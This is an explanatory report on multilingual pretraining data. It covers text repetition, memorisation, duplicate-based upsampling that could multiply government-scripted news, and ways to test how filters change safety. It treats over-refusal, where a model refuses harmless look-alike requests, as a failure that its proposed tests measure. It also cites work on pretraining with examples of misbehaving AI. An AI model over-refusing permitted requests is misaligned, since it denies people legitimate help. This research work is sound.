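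### Repeating scarce text

Filtering may leave very little text in the smaller languages, so developers often train the model on the same text more than once. Bergmanis and colleagues repeated text up to 2.5 times. The table's figures are in billions of tokens.

| Language | Unique text | With repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Latvian | 9.8 | 22.9 |
| Estonian | 15.4 | 26.1 |
| English | 397.4 | 397.4 |

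Even after repetition, the training data contained 17 times as much English as Latvian. The developers therefore also sampled the languages evenly during the first 7.5% and the last 25% of training. The finished model made fewer than one language error per 100 words in Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Gemma 2. However, each language had only two annotators. The developers also did not train a version without repetition, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from repetition.

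They capped planned repetition at 2.5 times because earlier research suggested that models start to memorise text after three or four repetitions. A document can be repeated more often than planned if the corpus already contains copies of it. One Estonian medical document was already there three times in Estonian and twice more in the translation data, and the model's continuation of it was unusually close to the original.

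Repeating a language's text makes sense only if the text is good enough. Bergmanis and colleagues left out Welsh and Basque, among other languages, mainly because they found too little good text. If a language's corpus is mostly scripture, repeating it increases scripture's share of all the model's training data without adding another point of view.

Penedo and colleagues repeat some documents in the training data. Their pipeline records how many copies of each document it found on the web before removing the duplicates. They noticed that their quality filters rejected documents with a moderate number of copies less often than unique documents or those with a great many copies. They repeat the group with the lowest rejection rate ten times and do not repeat groups with an above-average rejection rate. This improved scores on their tests. But when a government scripts a news story and dozens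 of newspapers print it, that story will also have many copies and few obvious faults. In a country with such a press, the method could multiply official text by up to ten. Before using it, a developer should check which publishers produced the documents it repeats most.

### Experiments with filtered pretraining

A few recent experiments have changed pretraining text and then measured a model's safety. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that scores text for risk and rewrites harmful passages to explain the harm, rather than simply deleting them, which preserves historical and scientific information. In a low-resource language, this rewriting would add noise unless the model doing it could write the language well.

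*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents in which an AI behaves well improved the trained models' conduct more than removing discussions of misbehaving AI did. The researchers also cite evidence that some toxic text in pretraining makes models safer, because the models learn to recognise what to avoid. They still think developers may need to remove especially harmful examples.

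Both results suggest that deletion alone is not very effective. No published experiment seems to have filtered pretraining text in several languages and then measured refusals or values in each. Penedo and colleagues trained models with and without their filters in nine languages, but tested only the models' ability. Waight and colleagues measured political answers in several languages, but added text instead of filtering it.

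Filtering results from English may not hold for other languages, because a model can use much of what it learns in one language when it works in another. If a developer removes instructions for a poison from the English text only, the model may learn them from Russian pages and give them to someone who asks in English. Removing hateful text from a small language may change little if the model has picked up the same attitudes from English.

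### How to check a filter

Before training a full-sized model on filtered data, a developer should have native speakers read a random sample of the documents the filter removed and some that only just passed. This check takes little work and would have exposed the faults in the C4 list.

The next step is to train three small multilingual models that differ only in their text for one language. The first gets the filtered text, the second gets the unfiltered text, and the third gets the unfiltered text minus randomly chosen documents containing as many tokens as the filter removed. The third model separates the effect of what the filter removed from the effect of having less text. All three should train for the same number of tokens. Penedo and colleagues trained a separate model of about 1.5 billion parameters for each language, which keeps the languages from influencing one another. This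 test uses multilingual models because that influence is part of what needs testing.

Base models don't refuse reliably, so each model then needs identical post-training. For 12 European languages, RefusEU provides suitable refusals, although Krasnodębska and colleagues caution that their synthetic examples may miss cultural nuances. Each model then gets the same tests in every language:

- harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, with irrelevant replies counted separately
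- paired political and value questions, along with factual ones that check comprehension
- open-ended writing in which native speakers count the errors per 100 words

For each measure, the filter's effect is

effect = result with the filter − result without it

Subtracting the filter's effect in English from its effect in the other language shows whether the filter makes the model's behavior in the two languages more or less alike. With 1,000 harmful requests per language and about 10% harmful answers, the margin of error is roughly 2.6 percentage points for the effect in one language and 3.7 for the difference between the effects in two languages. Each version of the model needs at least three training runs, as in the refusal experiment proposed earlier.

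The results only make sense together:

| Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Fluency | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Same | Same | The filter helps |
| Fall | Rises | Same | The model refuses more of everything |
| Fall | Same | Falls | The model may be less able to answer at all |
| Same | Same | Falls | The filter removes useful text |

If random removal produces the same pattern as the filter, the cause is the loss of text rather than which documents the filter removed. A filter can pass all three checks and still shift political answers, so the paired questions need to be checked separately.

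Some tests will be too hard for small models. Penedo and colleagues examined 197 ability tests and kept the 84 that gave a clear signal early in training. Value tests need the same selection, because a model that answers at random will seem unaffected by any filter. Mohri and colleagues found that a filter's benefit can reverse as models grow, so the developer should repeat the comparison at two or three model sizes. If the benefit shrinks with each increase in size, it may well be gone in the full-sized model.
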